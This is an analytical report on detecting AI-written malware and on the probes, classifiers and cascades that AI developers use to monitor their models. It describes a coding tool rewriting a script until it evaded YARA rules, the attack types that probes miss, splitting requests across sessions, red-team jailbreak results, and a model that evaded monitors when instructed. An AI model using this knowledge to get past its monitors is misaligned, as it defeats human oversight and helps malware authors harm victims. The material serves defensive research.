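Hortea and colleagues did not ask the model to avoid any particular signature, but Roedig, Murphy and colleagues (2026) did in *Detecting Vibe-Coded Malware*. At University College Cork, they used Cursor, an AI coding tool that selected the underlying model automatically, to write a shell script that packs a folder into an archive and sends it to a web server. Cursor also wrote YARA rules that matched the script. It then wrote a new version that the rules missed, and extended the rules to cover that version.

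After six rounds, there were seven scripts that did the same thing. Each new version Cursor wrote got past the existing rules, and each extension of the rules caught the version it targeted. The scripts differed mainly in how they represented the folder's name and which standard program sent the archive.

Roedig and colleagues then ran all seven scripts under the monitoring tools strace, which records a program's requests to the operating system, and Falco, which raises alerts when such events match its rules. Every script read the folder, started the archiving program and opened a connection to the server. Two Falco rules, one for the folder and one for the connection, detected all seven.

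Roedig and colleagues conclude that defenders should rely less on static analysis and more on behaviour. Their experiment only partly supports this, because it tested the two methods differently. Cursor had access to the YARA rules and was told to evade them, but it was not told to evade the Falco rules. The Falco rules also named the exact folder and network port, which a defender would not normally know in advance.

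The YARA rules were narrow as well. Roedig and colleagues note that a person would probably have made them more general, but general rules raise more false alarms. For example, a rule that looked for the archiving program's name would catch the last version of the script, which still calls the program by name, but it would also flag many harmless backup scripts. The study tested neither set of rules on harmless scripts.

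The experiment shows that a narrow text signature offers little protection against the next version of the code when a model can test it against that signature. It provides no evidence about data-flow rules or language models that read the scripts. Both would look for a connection between the folder and the network, regardless of how the script spells the folder's name.

### Scanners and classifiers on AI-written samples

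*CogniCrypt* (Edward and Eslamimehr, 2026) presents a detector that partly executes the program it examines, so the detector's results are weak evidence about static analysis. But the paper also tests four static detectors on 2,500 malicious Windows programs written by GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3. The table compares the static detectors' recall on these programs with their recall on a sample from the 2018 EMBER dataset.

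| Static detector | Recall on EMBER sample | Recall on AI-written programs |
|---|---|---|
| ClamAV, an antivirus scanner based on signatures | 94.1% | 40.5% |
| YARA rules | 95.2% | 55.0% |
| Decision trees on EMBER features | 96.8% | 66.5% |
| MalConv | 96.4% | 69.8% |

These would be large drops, but the published figures are inconsistent. According to the paper's list of datasets, the AI-written set contains no harmless files. If so, every flagged file is a correct detection, so precision must be 100% and accuracy must equal recall. But Edward and Eslamimehr report 50.1% precision and 45.3% accuracy for ClamAV. If the test did include harmless files, these figures imply that ClamAV flagged about half of them, which is hard to believe of a scanner that mainly looks for known malware.

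Even reliable figures of this kind would not show that AI authorship caused the drop. The AI-written programs were newly compiled, while the EMBER files had been in circulation, and classifiers such as MalConv rely heavily on file headers. To isolate the effect of authorship, someone would have to compile human-written malware the same way and run the same detectors on it.

*Fixing What You Broke* (Slubowski, 2025), published by the security training organization SANS, compared AI models with three established scanning services: VirusTotal, MetaDefender and Hybrid Analysis. Slubowski concludes that the AI models were significantly better at detecting AI-generated malware, and that ChatGPT was the best of them. This is plausible for new files, but a comparison made before antivirus companies have updated their products tests the scanners at their weakest. A high detection rate also means little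 if the model flags harmless files almost as often, as Llama 3.3 did in Chawla and Prasad's test.

### What security companies have seen

Two security companies have published figures from outside the laboratory. Both sell products that detect malware, so they have a commercial interest in the conclusions.

Arctic Wolf checked its collection of 22,331 files with marks of AI use against signature-based antivirus products. At the time of collection, 39% of the files had no detections, and only 16% had 40 or more. The company takes the 39% as a sign that much of this malware is structurally new. But it selected the files with rules that look for traces of AI, which also occur in harmless code, so some of the undetected files may have been harmless. There is also no comparable figure for human-written files of the same age and type, so the effect of AI authorship remains unclear.

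Arctic Wolf also ran some of the samples in its laboratory. Its own product, which uses machine learning to assess files before they run, blocked most of them, though the company does not give the number.

*The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), by Palo Alto Networks' threat research group Unit 42, reaches a more reassuring conclusion. Unit 42 collected 405 samples with any connection to AI, including cryptocurrency miners that merely had "ChatGPT" in their file names. Only 12 appeared on customers' protected computers between December 2024 and June 2025. Most of the others were researchers' demonstrations, samples that companies had used to test their defences, or ordinary malware with AI branding. Palo Alto Networks says its products blocked every sample that would otherwise have reached a customer.

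Unit 42 concludes that AI changes how malware is written but does not help it evade detection. However, it has little evidence about AI-written code. Of the five malware families among the 12 samples, only the FunkSec ransomware is clearly described as partly AI-written. Unit 42 counts seven variants of it, although its list of files shows eight. The other families mostly used AI as a lure or arrived in campaigns that did. The data end more than a year before publication, and all the samples came from malware reports and public collections, so they would not include AI-written malware that nobody had recognized.

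The blocking relied partly on dynamic analysis. The most widespread sample was disguised as a recipe application and carried a valid digital signature, which at first kept static detection from flagging it. Behavioural analysis and a sandbox then identified it. The two companies' figures are compatible because a file can escape every signature scanner on the day it appears and still be stopped when it runs.

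### Marks of AI authorship

Arctic Wolf could build its collection because language models often leave recognizable traces in source code. These include tutorial-like comments, numbered steps, document-style section headings, and emoji. Some malicious scripts contained citation markers from DeepSeek's web search, which the attackers had apparently copied along with the code.

Lindsay Kaye of HUMAN Security, a company that works on online fraud, describes similar signs in Help Net Security's *What AI-generated malware looks like under the microscope*. She looks for comments that describe every function in the same format, and for log messages with uniform structure and good grammar. Malware authors rarely document their work so carefully. Vouvoutsis and colleagues also found fewer comments in leaked malware than in harmless projects. A classifier that has learned to associate few comments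 with malware could therefore mistake an AI-written malicious script for ordinary software.

Compilation removes many of these marks, including the comments. Log messages often survive, along with any emoji in them, because the program needs the text to print it. Little of the author's style survives in the compiled code, and obfuscation makes the origin even harder to determine. Kaye says she has not knowingly reverse engineered malware written entirely by AI in her current job, so her list comes mainly from scripts and pieces of code that looked AI-written to her.

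None of these marks proves that AI wrote the code. Careful programmers also write uniform comments, and people have long copied example code, with its placeholder names, from the internet. An attacker can also edit a model's output or ask for a different style. Arctic Wolf adds that the marks make it harder to identify the attacker, because the same model leaves similar marks in code it writes for a state-sponsored group and for a beginner.

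AI authorship is not evidence that code is harmful. Programmers use the same models to write backup tools, websites and school exercises, so a detector for AI style would mostly flag harmless code. A company examining its own model's output learns nothing from authorship, because the model wrote every program. Kaye similarly says that, for defenders, knowing an attacker used AI is interesting context, but what matters is what the activity does on the target.

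### Harmful purpose and working capability

A detector can correctly identify a program as malicious even if the program would fail as soon as someone ran it. Static analysis is much better at detecting harmful purpose than at determining whether the code works.

Arctic Wolf found several Python scripts that tried to import Mimikatz, a well-known tool for stealing passwords, as if it were a Python library. The scripts' purpose was obvious from the text, but Mimikatz is a Windows program and no such library exists, so Python stopped with an error before it reached any malicious instruction.

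Other programs only partly work. A sample called `deepseek_rootkit` can spread to other computers and includes code for mining cryptocurrency, but bugs prevent it from hiding itself as a rootkit would. The program is therefore less capable than its name suggests, but an analyst who dismissed it because of the bugs would overlook a working worm.

Several properties that a program needs in order to work can be checked without running it. The table applies these checks to the file-encrypting program.

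| Check | A fault it could find | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | A missing bracket that stops the program from starting | Whether the instructions achieve anything |
| Libraries and functions | A call to an encryption function that does not exist | Whether the library is installed on the victim's computer |
| Types | A key in the form of text where the function needs bytes | Whether it is the right key |
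| Completeness | An empty function, or a placeholder instead of a server address | Whether a real address would answer |

How much these checks reveal depends on the language. A C compiler reports many type errors before it produces a program. Python and PowerShell usually report them only when the faulty line runs, although separate tools can find some in advance. If the model wrote only part of a project, an examiner may not be able to tell whether a function is missing or defined in another file.

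A serious fault is good evidence that a program will not work as written, but passing all the checks is much weaker evidence that it will. The program may still lack permission to open the files, be stopped by security software, or use a function that behaves differently in another version of Windows. It may also contain a logical error, such as decrypting with a slightly different key from the one it used to encrypt. A mathematical proof can sometimes rule out such an error in a small function, but such proofs are rare for whole programs. Hortea and colleagues instead decrypted the files that had arrived and compared them byte by byte.

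### When valid code behaves differently

Pianese, Orbinato and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated PowerShell Malware*, provide data on how well a syntax check predicts behaviour. They collected 1,944 samples of malicious code in PowerShell, a scripting language built into Windows, and paired each with a description in plain English. The samples (817 scripts and 1,127 one-line commands) came from existing malware, attack tools and public collections, not from AI. Pianese and colleagues trained four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on most of the samples, then had the models write code for 236 held-back descriptions.

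Between 68.6% and 93.4% of the generated scripts had valid syntax, depending on the model and whether the model was compressed. Microsoft's style checker found no problems in 33 to 44% of them, compared with 39% of the real malware, so a style check would have done little to distinguish the AI-written scripts from the real malware.

The researchers then ran each generated script and the corresponding real one in a sandbox. They recorded which rules from a public collection of rules for suspicious events each script triggered, and measured the overlap:

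overlap = rules triggered by both scripts ÷ rules triggered by either script

If the real script triggers rules A, B, C and D, and the generated one triggers A, B, C and E, they share three of five rules, an overlap of 60%. The best model, a version of DeepSeek-Coder, had a median overlap of 84.5%, and 48.4% of its scripts triggered exactly the same rules as the originals. It also had the highest share of scripts with valid syntax, 93.4%. Many scripts therefore passed the syntax check but did not behave quite like the malware they were meant to reproduce.

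Compressing the models to run on cheaper hardware showed even more clearly that syntax and behaviour can change independently. For DeepSeek-Coder, the share of valid scripts hardly changed, but exact matches in behaviour fell from 48.4% to 35.9%. For another model, Yi-Coder, the share of valid scripts fell from 84.7% to 68.6%, while exact matches barely changed, from 41.3% to 40.2%. Someone checking only syntax would have concluded that compression harmed Yi-Coder but not DeepSeek-Coder.

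A script could trigger the same rules without succeeding, for example by trying to steal a password and failing to get it. The sandbox also had its security software switched off and gave artificial responses to network requests, so the results show what the scripts did under favourable conditions. Pianese and colleagues did not measure how many of the generated scripts a malware scanner would detect.

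### Reliability has changed quickly

In late 2025, much of the published evidence suggested that AI-written malware often failed. Ars Technica's *5 AI-developed malware families analyzed by Google fail to work* (2025) also described those families as easy to detect. Around the same time, the security company Netskope ran scripts written by GPT-4 on two virtual machines. The scripts succeeded in 10 of 20 runs on one and 3 of 20 on the other. Reading the code alone cannot settle whether a program works, because that depends partly on the machine.

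GPT-5 succeeded 18 times out of 20 in Netskope's preliminary test. Hortea and colleagues' results with Claude Opus 4.6 are stronger because their programs had several parts that had to work together. Of the 100 programs written without a request for variety, 79 needed no extra attempts at any stage. Very small models did far worse. The largest of these, with 1.5 billion parameters, produced working code in 126 of 2,480 attempts at the file-finding part alone, and the five smallest never succeeded.

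A failed first attempt also reveals little about the code an attacker will end up with. Hortea and colleagues' system returned error messages to the model so that it could correct its code, and people can do the same by hand. Arctic Wolf interprets the broken samples it collected as evidence that beginners do this, asking repeatedly until something runs. Scholes (2026), in *AI malware*, written for the security company Expel, is more skeptical, arguing that effective malware still requires expertise and that low-skill attackers get low-quality results. The two views differ mainly on how far persistence can replace skill, which cannot be determined from a sample, whether or not it works.

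### What a score based on reading can measure

ExploitBench tests how well AI systems can exploit software flaws. It scores each exploit by running it, so an exploit gets no credit for merely looking convincing. OpenAI reports a score of 100% for GPT-6 Astra, a model it began to release in September 2026. The result comes with a warning that the model may have encountered the test material during training (contamination). A contaminated score can still show that the exploits work, but it is weaker evidence that the model could write one for an unfamiliar flaw. Success in a test environment also does not show that an exploit would get past a real organization's defences.

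Other benchmarks have a person or a language model read malicious code and grade it. The grader can tell whether the model that wrote the code complied with the request, which harmful operations the answer contains, and whether the code has obvious faults. This is enough to measure how often a model refuses. It can also be enough for a company to decide whether to block an answer, because someone who requests ransomware and receives a broken version may ask for a correction.

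Grading programs by reading them does not show how many would work. If a grader marks 90 of 100 answers as malicious, all 90 might run, or most might fail because a library is missing. Comparing the text with known malware does not solve the problem, because, as Pianese and colleagues point out, a script can closely resemble real malware and fail because of one small error, while an unusual-looking script can succeed. Their generated scripts often differed in wording from the originals but behaved in much the same way, so a score based on resemblance could underestimate a model's capability as easily as overestimate it.

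## How AI developers monitor what their models write

AI developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but users can sometimes get around this with a jailbreak, a prompt worded to bypass a model's safeguards. Many developers therefore add monitors, which examine the model's inputs, outputs or internal states and can block an answer. A monitor that checks code has to do so in time to block it, whereas someone grading malicious code for a benchmark can take as long as necessary.

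### One request, step by step

Suppose a user asks a chat model for a program that encrypts every file in a folder, deletes the originals and displays a payment demand. A complete monitoring system might handle the request like this:

1. Prompt check: a fast classifier scores the request. The payment demand makes this one easy to flag, but without it the user might be asking for a backup tool.
2. Internal states: as the model writes, a small classifier called an activation probe uses the numbers the model computes to estimate whether the answer is harmful.
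3. Output check: another classifier examines the answer itself, which may contain something the prompt did not mention, such as a function that sends the key to a remote address.
4. Escalation: if any of these scores is high enough, a slower language model examines the conversation.
5. Decision: the system passes the answer, blocks it, or gives the request to a less capable model.

Developers combine these steps differently, and some leave steps out. If the slower model examines only flagged cases and makes the final decision, the rates of the two stages multiply:

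overall recall = first-stage recall × second-stage recall on flagged harmful cases

overall false positive rate = first-stage false positive rate × second-stage false positive rate on flagged harmless cases

For example, the first stage might flag 99% of harmful requests and 2% of harmless ones. If the slower model in the second stage flags 95% of the harmful requests it receives and 5% of the harmless ones, overall recall is 94% and the overall false positive rate is 0.1%. The slower model examines only about 2% of the traffic. The first stage can raise some false alarms because the second can correct them, but the second cannot catch attacks that the first misses.

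### Activation probes

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each of its layers, it represents every token by a list of numbers called a hidden state, which also reflects the text before that token. A linear probe converts a hidden state into a score between 0 and 1:

score = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of learned weights of the same length, and b is a learned constant. Computing w·h means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. σ is the function that converts a decision-tree classifier's sum into a score. If h is (2, −1, 0.5) and w is (0.8, 0.4, −1), then w·h = 1.6 − 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.7. With b = −0.2, w·h + b is 0.5 and the score is about 0.62. Real hidden states have thousands of entries.

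To train a probe, the developer runs labeled prompts through the language model and stores the hidden states. Training then adjusts w and b, but not the language model, until harmful prompts score close to 1 and harmless ones close to 0.

Probes add little computation because the model already computes its hidden states to answer the user. For a hidden state of 5,000 numbers, a linear probe adds about 5,000 multiplications per token to the billions a large model already performs. By contrast, using a second model of similar capability to check every conversation could double the cost, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). However, a probe works only with the model it was trained on, and building one requires access to that model's internal states.

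### Combining scores over many tokens

A probe produces a value for every token, and the monitor has to combine these values into one. The simplest method is to average them, but this can hide a short harmful passage in a long prompt. For example, if a request for ransomware spans 20 tokens with a value of 5 each, and every other token has a value of −1, the average is negative for any prompt longer than 120 tokens.

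| Length of prompt | Average over all tokens | Highest average of 10 neighbouring tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 0.2 | 5 |
| 100,000 tokens | −1.0 | 5 |

With a threshold of 0, the overall average flags the short prompt but not the long one, although both contain the same request. Using the highest value avoids this problem but tends to raise more false alarms, because a long harmless prompt has more places where a few tokens might score high by chance.

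Kramár and colleagues compared several ways of combining the values:

- Moving average: after each token, the new average is half the token's value plus half the previous average. The monitor uses the highest average reached.
- Attention: the probe learns how much weight to give each token, then computes a weighted average.
- MultiMax: the probe has several sets of learned weights, called heads. It takes the highest value that each head produces anywhere in the prompt and adds these values together, much as MalConv keeps the strongest response of each filter.
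- Rolling attention: the probe computes a weighted average in every window of 10 tokens and uses the highest.

The attention methods use this formula, where v(j) is the value of token j and a(j) is its learned weight:

combined value = Σ a(j) · v(j) ÷ Σ a(j)

Ordinary attention sums over the whole prompt, and rolling attention sums over one window at a time. Both methods, like MultiMax, first pass each hidden state through a small neural network, so they are not linear probes.

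### The Gemini study

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested these probes on requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. They monitored only prompts, so their results do not show whether a probe can detect harmful code in an answer.

The training set had 3,175 examples, almost all of them short. Only 41 were conversations with several turns. The test data differed from it on purpose:

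- Ordinary requests: more than 33,000 short prompts about coding, and 812 long ones with whole code repositories attached. The long prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens.
- Harmless security requests: for example, a question about how the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax worked.
- Short and long attacks: some harmful requests stood alone, while others appeared at the beginning, at the end or late in the middle of a large amount of ordinary code.
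- Conversations: some became harmful after several turns, while others discussed security but stayed harmless.
- Jailbreaks: the researchers applied published techniques to some attacks and had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite others as stories. An automated judge checked that the stories still drew a harmful answer.

They trained each design 100 times from different random starting points and kept the version that did best on separate validation data, which they also used to set each probe's threshold. Because real attacks are rare, they weighted the false positive rate on ordinary requests ten times as heavily as the share of attacks missed, and 25 times as heavily as the false positive rate on harmless security requests.

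The older designs failed on long prompts in two opposite ways.

| Design | Long attacks missed | Long ordinary prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Rolling attention | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |

The first two designs missed nearly all the long attacks. The moving average and MultiMax found them but raised too many false alarms. Kramár and colleagues say at one point that attention raised false alarms on long prompts, but their figures show that it missed attacks.

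Only the last two designs did well on both measures. Training on long prompts was 22 times as expensive as training on short ones, because the hidden states did not all fit in the processors' memory. Rolling attention did nearly as well when trained on short prompts. The figures for long attacks are less certain than the others because at most 436 prompts remained after the researchers removed those that overlapped with the training data.

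The researchers also searched for new designs with AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly modifies programs and builds on the most successful ones. It tried about 2,500 designs and found one similar to MultiMax. The final version missed 4.8% of long attacks and flagged 1.7% of long ordinary prompts. Overall, it did not perform significantly differently from rolling attention, which the researchers chose for further tests.

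### Probes compared with language models

Instead of using a probe, developers can give the prompt to a separate language model with instructions for classifying it. Kramár and colleagues did this with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Test | Rolling-attention probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short requests flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Ordinary long requests flagged | 1.2% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
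| Harmless short security requests flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% | 6.7% |
| Harmless security conversations flagged | 11.5% | 19.7% | 13.1% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 8.6% | 16.0% |
| Long attacks missed | 3.0% | 6.1% | 13.4% |
| Attacks over several turns missed | 26.3% | 13.5% | 20.9% |
| Published jailbreaks missed | 2.4% | 8.7% | 10.6% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 42.5% | 20.7% | 33.9% |
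| Weighted error overall | 2.64% | 2.04% | 2.21% |

The probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language models. Kramár and colleagues claim in places that their probes outperform the language models, but Flash has the lowest weighted error here. The published weights and rates do not exactly reproduce the weighted errors, so the individual rates are more informative. The probe did better than Flash on long attacks and published jailbreaks, but it missed about twice as many of the stories and multi-turn attacks. One reason may be that its training data contained few conversations.

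The probe would make a poor filter on its own. With a false positive rate of 0.7%, it would block 7,000 of every million ordinary requests, probably far more than the number of attacks. In another version of the experiment, giving missed attacks less weight when setting the threshold lowered the false positive rate to 0.2%, but the probe then missed 17% of short attacks and 70% of the stories.

Combining the probe with a language model in a cascade worked better. The probe decides the clear cases alone, and Flash examines only the prompts that score between two thresholds. A cascade that cost about one fiftieth as much as Flash had a lower weighted error than Flash alone. The error was lowest when about 8% of prompts went to Flash, although an appendix gives the share as 3%. The advantage is uncertain because most of the confidence intervals overlap and the researchers compared threshold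 settings on the test data. Google has since deployed probes to detect misuse of Gemini.

Other research suggests that probes do worse on unfamiliar attacks. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) cites a study in which probes scored above 98% on familiar data but had learned trigger words and failed on other data. It also cites a comparison at a false positive rate of 1%, where probes had a recall of 43% and the best language-model monitor in the same study had about 55%. These results concern harmful or risky prompts in general, not requests for code.

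David and Fomin worked with three open-weight models. They added a short instruction after the user's message telling the model to classify it, took the probe's reading there, and removed the instruction before the model answered. This raised the average ROC AUC by up to about four percentage points on types of attack absent from the probe's training data. The meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked about as well as "malicious" and "benign" for ranking prompts, so asking for a classification seems to have mattered more than naming the categories.

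### OpenAI's monitor for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra describes a system that monitors the model's answers. For higher-risk uses, activation classifiers track the model's internal states as it writes. If they indicate that harmful content may follow, the system stops sending the answer to the user while a separate check examines the content. The system then either blocks the answer or resumes sending it. OpenAI trains and tunes the classifiers separately for each model because patterns of internal activity differ between them.

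If Astra were writing the file-encrypting program, a pause might come after it had written the code that lists the files but before it had written the code that encrypts them. The user would already have the first part, which is harmless without the rest. A later pause could leave the user with most of the program, so early detection matters more here than in a system that checks the whole answer before releasing it.

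OpenAI also puts all conversations through two tiers of checks. The first is a fast classifier that determines whether the content concerns cybersecurity, or biology and chemistry, which have similar safeguards. It doesn't have to decide whether the content is harmful, so a question about firewalls and a request for ransomware could both go to the second tier, a language model that OpenAI calls a safety reasoner. This model determines which category of a threat taxonomy, if any, the answer belongs to, and blocks answers in the high-risk categories. The blocked answers include some dual-use work, such as developing chained exploits, unless the user has special access.

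OpenAI tested the reasoning monitor on difficult cases from real traffic, cases from its investigators and synthetic examples, and reports that it performed comparably to GPT-5.5. That comparison alone does not show how much harmful code gets through.

OpenAI also attacked the model and its safeguards together. Previously reported jailbreaks produced no qualifying exploits on ExploitBench, but automated searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploit development, and OpenAI added countermeasures. One part of this testing used an estimated 200,000 GPU hours. The testers could often see the model's written reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, which outside attackers cannot see.

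Monitoring is still difficult when a user combines harmless-looking steps from several sessions or accounts, a possibility OpenAI acknowledges in its threat model. One answer might contain code that lists files, a second code that encrypts a file, and a third code that deletes one. A monitor that judged each answer separately could reasonably pass all three.

OpenAI uses another monitor to detect harmful actions that the user did not request, which matter when the model runs code itself. It examines the model's reasoning and actions and can pause or end a conversation. But it does not hold up each action for review, so harm can occur before it intervenes. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its reasoning. In tests, Astra sometimes evaded the monitors when instructed to.

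### Blocking rates for Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 gives more detailed results. The two products use the same underlying model, but Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only to selected partners. Fable 5 is available to the public with additional safeguards, including a two-stage monitor. A probe screens all traffic and sends anything suspicious to a language model trained as a classifier. The system uses the results of both to decide whether to block the conversation. If it does, an older, less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead on most interfaces.

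This differs from the Gemini cascade, where the probe alone decides clear cases of harm. Anthropic trained its classifiers on prohibited exchanges, jailbroken versions of them, and attacks from automated testers, with an emphasis on long tasks. Anthropic intends the classifiers to block writing, improving or debugging malware, among other uses.

In an internal test with no attempt to evade the safeguards, the classifiers prevented Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive tasks, according to The Hacker News (2026). Anthropic had set the system to block requests rather than hand them to Opus 4.8. The system card reports that the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts (99.3%) on ExploitBench, but on average only after 27 turns. The model may therefore have written something useful before it was flagged.

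Anthropic also built an automated attacker from a version of Claude Opus 4.7 without the usual refusals, and used it to try to get other models to complete short offensive tasks. The attacker had up to 400 turns, could divide a task into smaller parts, and could go back or start again after being blocked. It succeeded on 73% of tasks against Opus 4.7, 57% against Opus 4.8 and 5% against Fable 5. These figures are shares of completed tasks, not of individual harmful requests that got through. They reflect the models' refusals as well as the monitors, because the models had their standard safeguards. Anthropic doubts that the 5% result indicates a significant weakness, because some of the tasks were simple and dual-use.

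People also tried to break the safeguards.

| Testers | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single harmful questions, then some steps of longer attacks |
| Public bug bounty | About 100,000 attempts | Two jailbreaks, each for one simple task |
| Private bug bounty | 2,000 submissions | No successful jailbreak |
| Trajectory Labs | Five days to adapt an earlier method | Exploited a Firefox flaw and completed several simpler tasks |
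| 10a Labs | About 20 hours on creating ransomware | No success |
| Unnamed partner | 30 public jailbreaks | No compliance with single harmful requests |

Participants in the public bounty and most of the outside companies tested Opus 4.8 with safeguards very similar to Fable 5's. Bounty participants had no programmatic access to the model and could not return to an earlier point in the conversation after a block, which made their attacks harder.

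The results suggest that resistance to known jailbreaks does not reliably predict resistance to new ones. None of the 30 public techniques worked, but the UK institute developed its own within hours. Long tasks were harder for attackers, perhaps because they give the monitor more evidence. 10a Labs found that the classifiers recognized the pattern of an operation once enough of its parts appeared together. This should help when someone requests a program in pieces, but only if the pieces are in the same conversation.

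Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code that demonstrated an exploit. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a new classifier blocks this technique in over 99% of cases. That figure covers only this technique and does not measure overall recall. The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

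At launch, before that change, Anthropic said Fable 5 handed a request to the other model in under 5% of sessions. As The Hacker News notes, this figure includes justified blocks, so false alarms affected fewer than 5% of sessions. A session can contain many requests, so the share of requests affected is a different figure.

### Adding code scanners to a monitor

Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic describe monitors that consist of probes, topic classifiers and language models. They don't mention running YARA rules, capability rules, antivirus scanners or classifiers trained on malware files. They may still use conventional scanners without saying so, especially OpenAI, which withholds details of its safeguards that could help attackers.

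A code scanner could add a check that doesn't depend on how the user worded the request. The probe in the Gemini study missed 42.5% of attacks that Gemini had rewritten as stories. If such a story led a model to write ransomware, a data-flow rule could still detect that the program sends its encryption key to a remote address. The rule would also identify the relevant lines for the slower model or a human reviewer to check.

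Scanners could also help after an answer has reached the user. If analysts found a new piece of malware, the developer could search stored answers for the same code. Hortea and colleagues found that one sequence of code matched all 100 versions of an AI-written component, so such a search might also find related variants. But it would work only for answers the developer had kept, and OpenAI has agreed not to retain data for some customers.

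Simple rules would probably run fast enough, since SkillsMetric scored 142 agent skills a second. More thorough tools would be harder to use. *capa* needs a compiled program, and a syntax or data-flow rule may need a complete function before it can match. If the system sends the answer as the model writes it, the user could have most of the code before the scanner can classify it.

The scanner would still have trouble telling ransomware from a backup tool. If the user requested the program in pieces, each piece would look even more ordinary. An exploit for an unknown flaw may not resemble any known malware. An answer that explains an attack in words contains no code to scan.

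Scanners could also flag defensive work. An analyst might paste ransomware into a conversation and ask how it works. If the model quotes the encryption loop in its explanation, a signature for that ransomware will match the answer. The match is correct, but the model has not given the analyst anything new to attack with. A scanner that receives only the code lacks this context, which a language model can take into account by examining the whole conversation.

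False alarms would limit how a scanner could be used. Suppose a million answers include 100 harmful ones, of which the existing monitor catches 90. A scanner that caught half of the other ten but flagged 1% of harmless answers would add five detections and about 10,000 false alarms. If the scanner could block answers by itself, up to 10,000 more harmless answers would not reach users. If it could only send them to a slower model for review, most of those harmless answers might still get through, but the slower model would have to examine about 2,000 extra answers for each additional harmful one found.

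## Dual-use code, missing context and false alarms

A detector can describe a program correctly and still lead to the wrong decision about the person who asked for it. Better capability rules would not prevent a false alarm on the backup tool from the first section, because the code often doesn't contain the information that distinguishes it from ransomware.

### Three questions about the same program

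Whether a program deserves blocking depends on what it does, who is authorized to use it, and what that person will use it for.

| Question | File-encrypting program | Exploit for a known flaw | Main source of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does it do? | Encrypts files and deletes the originals | Makes vulnerable software run a command | The code |
| Who may use it? | The owner of the files, or someone the owner hired | Someone with permission to test the system | Contracts, account records |
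| What is it for? | Protecting files, or demanding payment for them | Checking a repair, or breaking in | Stated plans, later behaviour |

Whether someone is authorized to run code does not establish whether they intend harm. An employee allowed to run encryption software on a company's server could use it to extort the company, while someone who tests a stranger's website without permission may intend only to report any flaws they find.

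Even code that contains a payment demand may not be malicious, because a company might commission imitation ransomware to rehearse its response to an attack. An attacker can also send the demand by email, so its absence from the code is little evidence that the code is harmless.

### A proof-of-concept exploit

A proof-of-concept exploit is a program that shows an attacker could use a particular software flaw. Suppose a security engineer learns of a flaw in her company's web server. She asks a model for an exploit that makes the server create a harmless file, and runs it on a test copy to confirm that the server is vulnerable. She then installs the patch and runs the exploit again to check that it fails. An attacker could get the same program from the model, byte for byte, and run it against somebody else's server.

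Whole toolkits can also be dual-use. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking criminal who ran an open-source penetration-testing platform against companies' live web applications. A hired tester could run the same platform with the companies' consent.

The content of a request can still show how much of an attack the answer would complete. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) have experts rate this contribution while ignoring the user's stated purpose. Scanning a private codebase for common vulnerabilities contributes little. Writing an exploit for each vulnerability contributes a meaningful part, and a model that also finds targets and attacks them carries out nearly the whole operation. The experts also rate the possible harm, the skill involved, the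 benefit to defenders, and how often legitimate users make such requests.

These ratings can separate requests that fall under the same technique in ATT&CK, the catalogue of attack techniques that many capability rules refer to. Linder and colleagues compare two such requests, both for ways to make software start automatically, one on a Windows computer and the other on a Cisco network device. The experts rated the Windows request as low-risk and quite common among legitimate users, and the Cisco request as medium-risk and quite uncommon. A developer could therefore allow the first and block the second without knowing anything about the user. But the experts assigned the ratings by hand and sometimes disagreed, so a working filter would need a classifier that could reproduce their judgements.

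Linder and colleagues also show that a stated purpose can change whether a model complies. They wrote two requests for the same actions on a cloud account, including downloading files that might hold passwords and deleting the activity logs, and varied only the introductory wording. Three leading models refused one request and complied with the other.

Linder and colleagues consider this inconsistent, since the actions are equally harmful either way. An openly malicious introduction is arguably evidence, because few honest users would write one, but an attacker can leave it out, so refusing on that basis stops only careless attackers. A claim of good intentions is even weaker evidence, because anyone can type it.

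### Four categories for Claude Fable 5

Anthropic trains the classifiers that monitor Claude Fable 5 to sort cybersecurity requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, wipers and other malware; concealing code from antivirus software; sending out stolen data | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Developing exploits, penetration testing, gaining higher privileges on a system | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known legitimate users |
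| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems; finding vulnerabilities that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but still block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, repairing known vulnerabilities, analysing logs, reverse engineering malware | Allow |

The categories reflect how much a type of work helps attackers compared with defenders. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use some prohibited techniques, such as those for evading detection, but blocks these techniques because they can do so much harm. For high-risk work, it says the difference between legitimate and harmful cases is who is doing the work and under what authorization.

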